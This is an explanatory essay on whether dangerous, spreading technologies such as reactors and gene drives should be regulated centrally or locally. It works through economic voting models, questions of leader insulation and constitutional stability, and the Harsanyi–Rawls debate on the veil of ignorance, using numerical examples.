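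Local control over a technology that can spread from any region works like a polyarchy, where one approval is enough for a project to go ahead. If the technology is dangerous, a single region that permits it exposes everyone, which makes it a weakest-link risk. A safe technology whose benefits also spread, such as a published cure, is a best-shot case because everyone can gain once one region permits it. Regulators rarely know beforehand which case they face, so the choice between central and local control depends on how likely each case is and how much harm the wrong decision would do in it.

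Csaszar and Eklund (2026), in *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption*, express the effect of such rules as an appetite for risk. They convert each member's preferences into probabilities of approving a project, combine these probabilities under the organisation's rule, and work out what preferences would lead a single person to behave the same way. In their main example, two members consider a bet that wins or loses 10 with equal probability. The organisation treats the bet as equivalent to a sure loss of 2.5 if both members must approve it, and to a sure gain of 4.4 if either can.

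Both members are risk-neutral, because their satisfaction rises in a straight line with the amount won. They differ only in how readily they accept projects. One would take the bet if the chance of winning were at least 25%, and the other would require about 58%. Together they require 73% if both must approve and only 11% if either can approve. Both rules make the group's attitude more extreme than either member's, and the gap widens as the group grows. The numbers depend on the preferences chosen for the example, and the model assumes independent errors. Still, nine cautious regional regulators could together permit risks that none of them would accept if their own decision were final for the whole country.

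### Wrong permissions and wrong bans

Arcuri and Dari-Mattiacci assume that wrongly permitting a technology and wrongly banning it are equally likely and equally harmful. This is hard to accept for a weakest-link risk, because a wrong permission may spread harm to every region, while a wrong ban mostly harms the region that imposed it, whose residents go without a useful technology that their neighbours have. The table shows the two mistakes separately for nine regions.

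| | Local, *p* = 0.6 | Central, *p* = 0.6 | Local, *p* = 0.9 | Central, *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous technology: chance that someone permits it | 99.0% | 26.7% | 61.3% | 0.1% |
| Safe technology: average share of regions that permit it | 60% | 73.3% | 90% | 99.9% |

The basic model counts a safe technology as a complete failure unless all nine regions permit it, which happens only 38.7% of the time if *p* is 0.9. On average, 90% of regions would get the benefit, so the model exaggerates how badly local control handles safe technologies, though not the danger of permitting harmful ones. The central committee still does better with both kinds of technology.

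The asymmetry also affects how a central committee should vote. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) calculates how many members should have to approve a project. A simple majority is best if members are as likely to approve a bad project as to reject a good one, and good and bad projects carry equal weight. A larger majority is best if members are more likely to approve a bad project than to reject a good one, and bad projects carry more weight.

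Their formula shows how much more. Suppose a technology is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and the loss from permitting a dangerous one is ten times the gain from permitting a safe one. With nine experts who are each right 60% of the time, the best rule requires eight approvals. Compared with simple majority rule, this lowers the chance of permitting a dangerous technology from 26.7% to 0.4%, but it also lowers the chance of permitting a safe one from 73.3% to 7.1%. If the loss is twenty times the gain, all nine experts have to approve, and above about 38 times, even a unanimous committee should not permit the technology. With better experts, caution blocks far fewer safe technologies. If each expert is right 90% of the time and the loss is again ten times the gain, six approvals are enough, and the committee still permits 99.2% of safe technologies.

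A region's own ban gives it little protection against a weakest-link risk. Suppose a technology is worth 10 to each region that uses it, but its use anywhere creates a 50% chance that every region loses 100. Each region would ban it if no other region permitted it, because the expected loss of 50 exceeds the gain of 10. Once one region permits it, however, the others face that expected loss whatever they do, and each can gain 10 by permitting it too. One mistaken permission can therefore lead well-informed regions to abandon their bans, as long as further use does not add to the danger.

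### What turns an independent risk into a weakest-link risk

Few technologies fit either extreme exactly. Suppose a technology is dangerous and each wrong permission has probability *s* of harming everyone. If *N* regions each err with probability *q*, the chance that at least one of them harms everyone is 1 − (1 − *q* × *s*)^*N*. With nine regions that each err 10% of the time, this is 8.6% if *s* is 0.1, 37.0% if *s* is 0.5 and 61.3% if *s* is 1. If experts err 40% of the time, an *s* of only about 8.5% is enough to make local control as likely as a national committee to harm everyone.

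Copying raises *s* because a region can give others the means to use a technology even if it keeps its own equipment at home. Bostrom and colleagues report that, until the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how the hydrogen bomb worked, and all four kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. A reactor is hard to copy because each one needs fuel, a site and years of construction, but a design or a set of instructions can easily be sent to every country.

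Mobility has the same effect when the dangerous thing can cross borders. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia for hunting, expecting little harm. Many others could have done the same, but one was enough, and the rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Gene drives, which cause nearly all of an organism's offspring to inherit an altered gene instead of the usual half, combine mobility with copying. The altered organisms can spread from the place of release, and scientists elsewhere can follow published instructions for making them. A central authority cannot hedge against such a technology by permitting it in seven regions and banning it in two, because allowing it in one region may in effect allow it everywhere.

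When harm is irreversible, people lose the chance to correct a mistake before it reaches others. Bostrom and colleagues note that the unilateralist's curse is milder when people can undo an initiative, although they still waste resources on undoing it and may notice the damage too late. Authorities can reconsider a ban every year, but they cannot withdraw a release that has already spread. Suppose nine regions ban a dangerous technology, and each has an independent 1% chance every year of wrongly lifting its ban. Over twenty years, the chance that at least one does so is 83.6%. For a single national authority with the same annual chance of error, it is 18.2%.

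That 18.2% is still a serious risk, and irreversibility can also count against central control. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, argues that one very bad ruler can damage a country's wealth and institutions so badly that it performs poorly for many years. His argument is about governing in general, where many separate decisions partly offset each other. It applies to a dangerous technology whose harm stays local, but much less to one where a single permission can expose everyone, because spreading authority then lets more people make the irreversible mistake.

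## Who prefers central control when people want opposite things?

So far, we have assumed that everyone wants to permit safe technologies and ban dangerous ones, and that the only difficulty is telling them apart. But people can agree on every fact about a reactor and still disagree about building it, because some care more about cheap power and others about a small chance of an accident. A better committee of experts can't settle that dispute. *In or Out?* (Crémer and Palfrey, 1996) assumes that people choose between central and local control by forecasting which is more likely to produce the policies they prefer.

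### A predictable centre and an unpredictable district

In the model, policy is a point on a line. For reactors, the line could measure how strict the safety rules are, with moderate rules at zero, laxer ones below it and stricter ones above. Every voter has an ideal point and is worse off the further policy is from it. Under local control, a majority vote in each district selects the ideal point of its median voter, for whom as many others in the district want stricter rules as want laxer ones. Under central control, all the districts vote together and one policy applies everywhere. Voters know their own ideal points but are unsure about everyone else's, even in their own district.

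Voters don't know which policy each system will produce. Central control reduces this policy risk by pooling the districts. Suppose the medians of twenty districts vary independently around zero with a variance of 2. Their average has a variance of 2/20 = 0.1, because strict and lax districts partly cancel out. If opinion is spread evenly around the middle, the national median will be close to that average. The central policy is therefore likely to be moderate, while a single district's policy could be far to either side.

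*Political Confederation* (Crémer and Palfrey, 1999) shows that moderates want more centralisation than extremists do. A moderate is happy with the moderate policy she can expect from the centre, and has reason to fear that her own district would choose an extreme one. An extremist is unlikely to get what she wants from the centre, but has a better chance locally if her neighbours tend to share her views.

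The following example is a simplified illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a voter's loss is the square of the distance between policy and her ideal point *x*. Her expected loss is then the squared distance from *x* to the average policy, plus the variance. Half of the variation in opinion lies between the twenty districts and half within them. A voter at *x* therefore expects a local policy of *x*/2 with a variance of 1, and a central policy of about 0 with a variance of about 0.1. Her expected losses are:

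central control: *x*² + 0.1

local control: (*x* − *x*/2)² + 1 = *x*²/4 + 1

Central control gives the smaller loss when 0.75*x*² is less than 0.9, or when *x* is within about 1.1 of zero. With only two districts, pooling removes less of the risk and the limit falls to about 0.9. Crémer and Palfrey likewise find that support for centralisation rises with the number of districts.

The table applies these formulas to 100 people, before and after many of them move to the extremes.

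| Distance of ideal point from zero | Expected loss, central | Expected loss, local | Preferred system | People before | People after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1 | Central | 30 | 10 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.25 | Central | 40 | 20 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 2 | Local | 30 | 70 |

At first, 70 people prefer central control. After the move, only 30 do, although each system is still expected to produce the same policy for a person at a given point. This matches another of Crémer and Palfrey's results, that support for centralisation falls as ideal points become more varied.

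In the illustration, this result holds only if the forecasts stay fixed. If everyone's ideal point moved twice as far from zero and voters knew it, local policy would also become harder to predict. Both expected losses would quadruple, the limit would double to about 2.2, and nobody would switch between preferring central and local control. Where people live can matter more than how extreme they are. If like-minded people gathered in the same districts until 80% of the variation in opinion lay between districts, the limit would fall from 1.1 to 0.7, even though nobody's opinion had changed. Voters would be more confident that their neighbours agreed with them, so they would see less risk in local control.

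### Putting centralisation to a vote

A country can choose between central and local control in a national referendum, or it can let each region vote and adopt the system that most regions prefer. Lockwood (2004), in *Decentralization via Federal and Unitary Referenda*, explains that in Crémer and Palfrey's 1996 model, with many regions of equal size, central control wins in most regions whenever it wins the national vote. It can also win in most regions but lose the national vote. Crémer and Palfrey call this pattern the principle of aggregation.

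The illustration produces the same pattern if there are very many districts and only a fifth of the variation in opinion is between them. About 49.5% of voters then prefer central control, but about 63% of districts have a majority for it. Most districts are moderate and narrowly favour central control. The more extreme districts oppose it by wider margins, which affect a national vote but not a count of districts.

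This depends on moderate regions being the most common, as they are in the bell curves that Crémer and Palfrey mostly use. Lockwood studies a different model, in which centralisation saves money, and finds that the result depends on the shape of the distribution. With many regions and opinion balanced around the middle, the two referendums agree if regional medians are spread evenly. The referendum that counts regions leads to more centralisation if the medians bunch in the middle, and generally to less if they bunch at the two ends. A country split between regions that strongly favour a technology and regions that strongly oppose it would therefore be more likely to keep control local if each region had one vote.

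Either referendum can select the system with the higher total loss, because a vote does not measure how much each person cares. In the table, 70 of the original 100 people prefer central control, but the total expected loss for all 100 is 170 under central control and 140 under local control. Each moderate gains at most 0.9 from centralisation, while each person at a distance of 2 loses 2.1. Lockwood points out that total satisfaction is always higher under local control in Crémer and Palfrey's model, where central policy is no cheaper to provide. Their result therefore explains why a majority might centralise but does not justify that choice.

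Voters deciding whether to centralise may also have to choose how regions are represented at the centre. In *Political Confederation*, Crémer and Palfrey consider giving regions equal weight, weighting them by population, or combining the two. Equal weight can reduce policy risk because no single region dominates. If three regions have independent medians with a variance of 1, their simple average has a variance of 0.33. If one region has 80% of the population and the others have 10% each, weighting by population doubles this to 0.66. Voters in large and small regions generally disagree about representation, while moderates and extremists disagree about centralisation.

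With two districts, some combination of centralisation and representation can always survive a majority vote. With three or more, majorities often prefer option A to B, B to C and C to A. The system a country adopts may then depend on the order in which people vote on the options.

### What replaces the uniform policy?

The Crémer and Palfrey results described so far assume, as Oates's theorem does, that a central authority imposes the same policy everywhere. Lockwood (2002), in *Distributive Politics and the Costs of Centralization*, objects that this assumption doesn't follow from any account of how governments behave. It also doesn't fit the evidence. American federal grants, for example, vary with a state's income and its effort to raise taxes. Lockwood instead models a legislature of regional delegates who choose which local projects to fund from national taxes.

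Each delegate judges a project in another region by its effect on the delegate's own region, minus the share of the cost that the delegate's region pays. Lockwood calls this difference the net spillover. If all net spillovers are negative, the legislature funds projects in a bare majority of regions, choosing those that burden the other regions least. Otherwise it funds every project with a positive net spillover. In both cases, a project's value to its host region does not affect the choice.

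Suppose three regions share all costs equally and no project benefits other regions. A project in region A costs 30 and is worth 100 to its residents. One in B costs 3 and is worth 10, and one in C costs 6 and is worth 5. The legislature funds B and C because they are cheap, for a total net benefit of 6. Under local control, A and B would fund their own projects and C would not, for a total net benefit of 77. Centralisation does worse here because the legislature funds the wrong projects, even though it is free to treat regions differently.

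Such a legislature can fund fewer projects because one of them has become more useful to everyone. For example, if B's project also brought a benefit of 2 to each neighbour, its net spillover would become positive and the legislature would fund B alone. Lockwood also finds that greater differences between regions increase the advantage of local control only under quite strict conditions. He notes that this is consistent with studies by Wallis and Oates, among others, that found no strong evidence that linguistic and ethnic diversity leads to more fiscal decentralisation.

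Lockwood's 2004 article uses a simpler legislature. A randomly chosen delegate proposes projects for just enough regions, also chosen at random, to win a majority. With three regions, each has a two-thirds chance of receiving a project, regardless of how much its residents want one. Suppose a project costs 10 under local control but 9 under central control because of bulk buying. A resident who values the project at *b* can then expect a net benefit of ⅔(*b* − 9) under central control.

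If everyone in a region agrees on the project's value, the region prefers central control when that value is between 9 and 12. A region that values the project at 11 gets 1.33 under central control and 1 under local control. At 30, it gets 14 under central control and 20 under local control, and at 4 it loses 3.33 under central control but nothing under local control. Regions with middling valuations again favour central control, but this time because they don't mind much whether they receive the project, so the saving matters more to them than being able to choose.

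In Besley and Coate's model, the drawback of centralisation depends on how well the delegates cooperate. When one region's delegate decides alone, voters can't be sure whose interests will count. If the delegates instead maximise their combined satisfaction, this uncertainty disappears, but each region gains by electing someone who wants more spending than its residents do, because the whole country shares the bill.

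Suppose this cooperative legislature serves two identical regions that each value safety inspections at 4, so the ideal level is 4 in both. With no spillover, each region elects a delegate who values inspections at 8, and the legislature buys 8 for each region. It buys about 5.4 at a spillover of 0.2, and 4 only at 0.5, when residents care equally about both regions. As a result, central control does better than local control only when the spillover exceeds about 0.24. A uniform rule set by a benevolent central government would be ideal for these identical regions at any spillover.

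The central authority may also set only a minimum standard and let regions go further. Crémer and Palfrey, in *Federal mandates by popular demand*, find that voters choose minimums that are too strict. Gordon and Landa (2020) caution that decentralisation remedies national political conflict only under some conditions. A state that wants more public provision than the national government offers can add its own, but a state that wants less cannot easily undo a national programme.

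The risk of losing office also affects whether politicians prefer central control. *Decentralization and Ideology* models a leader who decides which of two regions to control centrally, knowing that a rival may win the next election and inherit the arrangement. Central control lets the leader choose policy now, but it may let the rival do so later. The leader often controls the hostile region and leaves the friendly one free. The leader leaves both free only if the leader and the rival are more extreme than the regions and the arrangement has more than a one-in-three chance of binding the next leader.

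For example, suppose the friendly region's ideal point is −1, the incumbent's is −3 and the rival's is 3, and the arrangement has a 90% chance of binding the next leader. If both leaders care only about ideology, the incumbent frees the friendly region when the chance of re-election is below about 77%, and frees both regions only when it is below about 6%. Authority has changed hands in this way under the United States Clean Air Act, which let California set stricter air quality standards than the federal ones. The Trump administration ended this arrangement in 2019, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022.

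### Catastrophes and unequal stakes

In Crémer and Palfrey's models, policy risk comes from uncertainty about what others will vote for, not about what a technology will do. Moderates' preference for central control also depends on a moderate policy being available. Suppose the only options are a complete ban at 2 and unrestricted use at −2. A voter whose ideal policy is at zero then loses 4 whichever option wins, so she has no reason to prefer central control for its moderation. A yes-or-no licence can be close to this case, while a choice between stricter and laxer safety rules leaves more room for compromise.

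Catastrophic losses can also change which voters prefer central control. The voter at 2 in the illustration prefers local control because her expected loss is 2, compared with 4.1 under central control. Suppose she would lose an additional 100 if policy ended up more than 3 away from her ideal point, and that both forecasts follow a bell curve. The chance of this extra loss is about 2.3% under local control and practically zero under central control. Her expected loss under local control therefore rises to about 4.3, which is more than the 4.1 under central control, so she would prefer central control.

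The same additional loss has the opposite effect on a voter at 4, who already preferred local control and now prefers it much more strongly. The central policy is almost certain to be more than 3 away from her ideal point, while the local policy has about a 16% chance of being that far away. So the rule that extremists prefer local control may fail for only fairly extreme people who fear a disaster at home, yet hold for those who would regard even a moderate national policy as a disaster.

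Stakes may differ in size as well as direction. In the illustration, two people at the same distance from a policy suffer the same loss, but in a reactor accident one of them might lose a little money and the other her home. Multiplying all of one person's losses by ten would not change which system she prefers, or her vote. If the losses of the 30 people at a distance of 2 in the original population were ten times as large, the total expected loss would be 1,277 under central control and 680 under local control, but central control would still win by 70 votes to 30.

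## How free should a central authority be to act?

A majority can put a central authority in charge even when the people who lose most from its decisions voted against it. A constitution can protect those people by letting a minority block the authority, but that minority can then also block useful decisions. Aghion, Alesina and Trebbi (2002), in *Endogenous Political Institutions*, ask how large the blocking share should be if people choose it behind a veil of ignorance, before they know their own interests.

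They call this share insulation and write it as *M*. A leader can act only if at least 1 − *M* of the population agrees. If *M* is one half, the leader needs a simple majority, and if it is one third, the leader needs a two-thirds supermajority. When *M* is zero, any single person can stop the leader, and when it is one, nobody can. The version that Aghion, Alesina and Trebbi (2004) published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* poses the same trade-off, which the 2002 working paper solves as follows.

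### A useful reform or a theft

Everyone has an income of 1 if nothing changes. A good leader proposes a reform, such as a national programme of reactors, that gives person *i* an income of (*λᵢ* + *a*) × *γ* instead. A bad leader tries to take part of people's wealth. Events happen in this order:

1. People choose *M* without knowing their own *λᵢ*.
2. Each person learns her *λᵢ*, which measures how well the reform suits her.
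3. The leader proposes the reform or attempts the theft.
4. A common shock *a* makes the reform better or worse for everyone by the same amount.
5. People block the leader or let the leader proceed.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *λᵢ* | How well the reform suits person *i*, spread evenly over a range | 0.2 to 2.2 |
| *l* | Width of that range | 2 |
| *γ* | Scale of the reform's value | 1 |
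| *A* | Largest possible shock, with *a* equally likely to fall anywhere from −*A* to *A* | 1 |
| *p* | Probability that the leader is good | 0.8 |
| *b* | Share of wealth that a bad leader takes from each victim | 0.5 |

A bad leader has to spare 1 − *M* of the population to avoid being stopped, so each person has a probability *M* of becoming a victim. If people are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average result, the best level of insulation is

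*M* = ½ − [2*Ab*(1 − *p*)/*p*] / (*l*²*γ*)

or zero if this is negative. The example gives ½ − 0.25/4, or about 0.44, so the leader needs the support of about 56% of the population.

At that point, the expected gain from giving the leader slightly more freedom equals the expected loss. Raising *M* by one percentage point makes a good leader's reform one percentage point more likely to pass. The extra reforms that pass are worth 0.125 more than the status quo to the average person, so the expected gain is 0.8 × 0.01 × 0.125 = 0.001. The expected loss from a bad leader rises by the same amount, 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.001.

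If all leaders were good, the best *M* would be 0.5, because preferences are spread evenly around the middle and so a majority supports the reform exactly when the average person gains from it. Distrust lowers *M*, to 0.25 if only half of leaders are good and to zero if a third or fewer are. More uncertainty about the reform also lowers *M*. If *A* doubles, one more point of insulation raises the chance of reform by only half a point but exposes people to as much extra theft as before, and the best *M* drops to about 0.38. A wider spread of preferences raises *M*.

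A more valuable reform justifies more insulation. Aghion and colleagues use this to explain why democracies give their leaders more power in wartime and why countries with very high inflation often make their central banks independent. But in the basic formula *M* never exceeds one half, however valuable the reform. Doubling *γ* in the example raises *M* only from 0.44 to 0.47. The formula can therefore explain why a country would relax a supermajority rule in an emergency, but not why people behind a veil would let a leader act against the majority.

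### Polarisation without risk aversion

To represent polarised stakes, Aghion and colleagues move a share Δ of the population to each end of the range and leave the rest spread evenly between them. The average stays the same. The best level of insulation becomes

*M* = ½ − [2*Ab*(1 − *p*)/*p*] × (1 − 2Δ)² / (*l*²*γ*)

With a quarter of people at each extreme, *M* rises from 0.44 to 0.48. If people kept *M* at 0.44, a good leader's reform would pass about 48% of the time, down from 54% before polarisation, because the quarter at the bottom would supply more than half of the votes needed to block it. Because fewer people are in the middle, raising *M* by one percentage point now makes the reform two points more likely to pass, a larger effect than before. It adds the same exposure to theft as before, so people accept a freer leader.

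This depends on the two extremes being equally large. If people gather only at the bottom, the danger of blocking is greater but the reform is also less valuable on average, so the best *M* may rise or fall.

### Polarisation with risk aversion

Aghion and colleagues represent risk aversion by a threshold. Anyone whose income falls below zero is ruined and has a utility of −*u*, so a larger *u* means greater risk aversion. All leaders are good in this version, which removes theft as a reason for checks. Without polarisation, the best level is

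*M* = [1 + *lγ* + *u* − √(*u*² + 2*lγu* + 2*lγ*)] / (*lγ*)

Suppose *λᵢ* runs from −0.8 to 3.2, so *l* is 4, and *γ* and *A* are both 1. The best *M* is 0.47 when *u* is 1, 0.36 when *u* is 5 and 0.32 when *u* is 10. Behind the veil, each person knows that the reform may ruin her, so she wants it to pass only after a good shock. A low *M* ensures this, because the reform has wide support only after a good shock.

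The central result of the paper combines the two. Polarisation calls for a freer leader when people are risk-neutral, but for a more constrained one when they are sufficiently risk-averse. More people at the bottom means a greater chance of being one of them, and the ability to block the reform works as insurance. Applying the same model to the example gives these values of *M*:

| Risk aversion (*u*) | Nobody at the extremes | 10% at each extreme | 25% at each extreme |
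|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.469 | 0.478 | 0.490 |
| 5 | 0.364 | 0.353 | 0.375 |
| 10 | 0.322 | 0.300 | 0.375 |

With mild risk aversion, polarisation still raises *M*. With stronger risk aversion, it lowers *M*, as Aghion and colleagues predict, but only up to a point. When a quarter of people are at the bottom, the founders want the reform to pass only if the shock is good enough to keep that whole group from ruin. Even then, the group would oppose the reform because its members would be worse off than under the status quo, so *M* has to rise to stop them from blocking it.

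When *u* is 5, the chance that the reform passes falls from 33% to 23% to 10% as polarisation increases. Risk-averse people in a polarised society thus want fewer risky reforms, although this doesn't always require a lower *M*. Another weakness of the working paper's proof is that it centres preferences on zero, which makes the reform worse than the status quo on average. The interaction is a plausible result from a simple model, and its exact form depends on who is at the extremes and how badly they could be hurt.

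A leader can also tax everyone and pay some opponents to accept a reform, which lets people keep more power to block it. When taxation wastes more of the money, buying off opponents becomes more expensive, so people want the leader to be more insulated. But the leader pays only enough opponents to avoid being blocked, starting with those who are almost indifferent and so accept the smallest payments. People whom the reform would ruin may get nothing, so it can pass without being safe for them.

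### When doing nothing is the danger

Risk aversion has this effect only when the reform is a gamble and the status quo is safe. Aghion and colleagues point out that the effect would reverse if the reform removed a risk, as unemployment insurance does. People who fear losing their jobs want a leader who can introduce the insurance without much obstruction.

With a dangerous technology, either changing the status quo or keeping it may be the riskier choice. Licensing a new reactor exposes people to an accident they don't face today, so risk-averse people would want licensing to be easy to block. Closing an old reactor with a cracked vessel removes such a risk, so the same people would want closure to be hard to block. A single value of *M* can't serve both purposes, but a constitution could require the consent of 60% of the population to license a reactor and only 40% to close one.

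This works less well when people disagree about which option is safe. People who fear power cuts more than accidents would see the closure as the risky option and want the two thresholds swapped.

### Voters who know which side they are on

Behind the veil, people don't know whether they will want the reform. Attanasi, Corazzini and Passarelli (2016), in *Voting as a Lottery*, consider voters who know what they want but not how many others agree. Two rival proposals come before an assembly. Each voter gains from one and loses from the other, and if neither gets enough votes, the status quo remains. Her ideal number of votes for passing a proposal, when it lies between a bare majority and unanimity, is

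*m*/2 + *σ*² × ln *R* / (*w* + *μ*₁ − *μ*₂)

where *m* is the total number of votes, *w* is her own number of votes, and *R* is her loss if she is defeated divided by her gain if she wins. She expects *μ*₁ of the other votes to go to her side and *μ*₂ to the other, and *σ*² is the variance of that forecast.

Suppose an assembly has 101 members with one vote each, and a member thinks that each of the others has a 55% chance of agreeing with her. If defeat would harm her twice as much as victory would benefit her, she wants a threshold of about 52 votes. If the harm would be ten times the benefit, she wants about 56. If she instead puts the chance of agreement at only 45%, she wants unanimity in both cases.

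Consistent with Aghion and colleagues, more risk-averse voters prefer higher thresholds, and therefore a less insulated leader. Loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, has the same effect. If the member facing the tenfold loss gave losses double weight, her preferred threshold would rise from about 56 votes to about 57. Voters with more votes prefer lower thresholds because they are more likely to be on the winning side.

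Overconfident voters treat new information as more reliable than it is. After a favourable poll they settle for too little protection, and after an unfavourable one they demand too much, at least if they are overconfident enough. A threshold set just after a reactor accident, or after a long period without one, may therefore reflect recent experience too closely.

Attanasi and colleagues also consider how such voters would agree on a constitution. They assume everyone must consent, which gives weak members and minorities leverage because they have the most to lose from later decisions. The likely outcome is a high threshold that protects them.

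### Founders who expect to rule

The outcome is very different when the founders don't need anyone else's consent and know they will hold power. Aghion and colleagues describe a minority that likes the reform, writes the constitution and can always appoint the leader. Because its leaders will never take its members' wealth and will propose only what its members want, the minority has no reason to accept checks on them and chooses a very high *M*.

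In the first example, the tenth of the population with a *λᵢ* above 2 gains from the reform even after the worst possible shock. If these people wrote the constitution and knew that leaders would never rob them, they would choose an *M* of at least 0.9, so that the reform would always pass. They would have chosen 0.44 behind the veil.

Founders who expect to lose power do the opposite and choose more checks. A rich minority that expects poorer citizens to gain the vote, for instance, has more wealth for a future leader to take. In the example, someone with four times the average wealth would choose an *M* of 0.25. Aghion and colleagues read the United States Constitution partly in this way. The Supreme Court struck down a federal income tax in the 1890s, and only a constitutional amendment almost 20 years later overcame the block. They also report that in 16 rich countries, social spending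 tends to be higher where the constitution is more recent, with a correlation of 0.52.

Aghion and colleagues test their account of founders by comparing ethnic fractionalisation across countries, meaning the chance that two randomly chosen people belong to different ethnic groups. It averages 0.31 in the 69 countries that the research organisation Freedom House rated free in 1990, and 0.57 in the 41 rated not free. It is also higher in presidential systems (0.54) than in parliamentary ones (0.30). Aghion and colleagues conclude that dominant groups in divided countries insulate their leaders to keep other groups from having a say.

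The evidence is weaker than these averages suggest. The estimated effect of fractionalisation on political freedom falls by almost half after controlling for national income. Ethnic diversity is also a poor measure of how far people disagree about a reform. Presidents are counted as more insulated than prime ministers, although a president facing a hostile legislature may be easier to block than a prime minister with a solid majority. Even if the pattern is real, two explanations fit it equally well. In a polarised country, risk-neutral people behind a veil would choose more insulation, and so would a ruling group that wanted to stay in control.

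### Will the rule last?

Later voters may change whatever level of insulation the founders choose. The economists Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson studied which voting rules would survive if voters used the rule itself to decide whether to replace it. They found that if every vote counts equally, only simple majority is stable. Gafni (2025), in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, drops the requirement of equal votes and finds that, under certain assumptions, only a dictatorship is stable.

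This can happen, for example, when three people decide by majority. Suppose each is equally likely to favour or oppose any future proposal, independently of the others. Under majority rule, each gets the result she wants 75% of the time. Two of them could vote to replace majority rule with a rule under which proposals pass only if both of them agree. Each would still get her way 75% of the time, so neither has a reason to refuse, but the third person would lose her influence. The two could then agree to let either of them pass a proposal alone, which again gives each her way 75% of the time. Either one could then make herself the sole ruler without anyone else's consent.

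In the first two steps, voters accept a change that brings them no benefit. Gafni's result assumes that indifferent voters may do this, and some other rules survive if indifferent voters keep the current rule instead. Voters in the basic model also don't think ahead. If the two could foresee the last step, each might reject the first for fear of losing everything, and Gafni examines such foresight as a possible source of stability.

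Many countries try to prevent such a slide by requiring a larger majority to amend the constitution than to pass a law. Aghion and colleagues suggest that risk aversion is one reason for the larger majority, because changing the rules creates more uncertainty about who will win and lose than an ordinary law does. But Gafni warns that a government that controls budgets, appointments and emergency powers may be able to make the stricter rule meaningless without amending it.

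### From checks to central and local control

These models cover checks on a single authority, not the division of power between central and local government. When people block a leader in Aghion and colleagues' model, the whole country keeps the status quo, whereas under local control one region can reject the reactor while its neighbours build. So the fact that polarised, risk-neutral people want a freer leader doesn't imply that they want central control. In Crémer and Palfrey's model, support for central control fell as opinion became more varied. The two results are compatible, because people can prefer local control and still want whatever authority they have to be able to act.

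The case for central control depends on the checks that come with it. People might accept a national licensing authority that needs the consent of 60% of them but reject one that can act without anyone's consent. Every regional government faces the same trade-off with its own residents. Local control doesn't protect a minority within a region from a regional leader whom nobody can block.

Regions can also check a central authority. Suppose the national government may license the reactor only if seven of ten equally large regions agree, so that any four can block it. *M* is then 0.4 as a share of regions, but as a share of people it depends on where opponents live. If each region decides by majority vote, opponents who make up just over 20% of the population can block the licence if they hold bare majorities in four regions, while opponents who make up almost 65% can fail to block it if they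 are everyone in three regions and narrowly lose the other seven.

For a weakest-link risk, such a regional veto is useful while the technology is still banned everywhere, because it makes it harder to permit something that could harm everyone. If the technology is already in use, a ban needs the regions' consent, and the same four regions can keep the whole country exposed by withholding it.

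## How would someone choose who did not know their own place?

People who profit from a reactor will want their region to keep its veto over a national ban, while people downwind will want to abolish the veto. Neither side has much reason to accept the other's argument. Behind a veil of ignorance, neither would know which side they were on. Choosing an institution that way takes four steps:

1. List the institutions on offer, such as local and central control.
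2. List the positions a person might hold under each, such as gaining from the technology or losing by it.
3. Assign a result to each position, allowing for the chance that the technology goes badly wrong.
4. Choose a rule for weighing the results, and pick the institution that does best under it.

Facts and forecasts can help identify the positions a person might occupy and the results for each, but they do not determine how to weigh them. The main theories of the veil of ignorance differ on how to do this weighing.

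### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, defends a version of the veil that he first proposed in the 1950s. If a rich man prefers capitalism because he would be only a minor official under socialism, Harsanyi calls this a personal preference. For Harsanyi, the man makes a moral judgement only if he chooses as though he had the same chance, 1/*n*, of taking the place of each of the *n* people in the society.

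Harsanyi's chooser then picks the system with the highest expected utility, where utility measures how much a result matters to the person who gets it. Because the chances are equal, this is the average utility of everyone in the society:

(*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *uₙ*) / *n*

Self-interested choice behind the veil therefore leads to the same answer as a form of utilitarianism, the view that the best arrangement is the one that produces the most welfare.

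Taking someone's place includes taking on their tastes. Harsanyi writes that to judge a diet rich in fish for a group of students, one has to ask whether the students like fish. Someone judging a reactor beside a fishing village would have to value the coast as the villagers do. The philosopher John Rawls doubted that people could compare one person's satisfaction with another's in this way. Harsanyi replied that people do it whenever they decide which friend most needs their time, and that such judgements are often wrong but not meaningless.

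### Attending to the worst position

Rawls uses a thicker veil in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). People behind it do not know their class, wealth or abilities, or even their psychological tendencies or idea of a good life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that they also do not know their historical circumstances. They might therefore not know whether their society already depends on the technology they are discussing.

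Rawls thinks people who know so little should not assign probabilities to becoming one person or another. They should follow maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst result is best. For a whole society, this rule leads to his difference principle, which judges institutions by how well the worst-off person does under them. He thinks maximin suits people who have no reliable probabilities, care little about doing better than the guaranteed minimum, and face alternatives that could have intolerable results. He does not recommend it for everyday choices.

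Harsanyi objects that maximin leads to absurd choices. In one of his examples, someone in New York can take a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago, but would have to fly there. The worst result of flying is death, so maximin rules out the Chicago job however safe the plane is. In another example, two patients have pneumonia and there is only enough antibiotic for one. One is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Under the difference principle, the drug goes to the cancer patient, who is worse off, although the healthy patient would gain far more from it.

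Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, replied that maximin as a standard of fairness is very different from maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty, and gave reasons for the standard that do not rely on the rule. This weakens the objection based on the flight example. Rawls replied to the example of the patients that maximin is for judging a society's institutions, not a doctor's decision. Harsanyi answered that a country faces the same choice when it divides scarce medical staff among hundreds of thousands of patients, and asked how many people it takes before a different moral principle applies.

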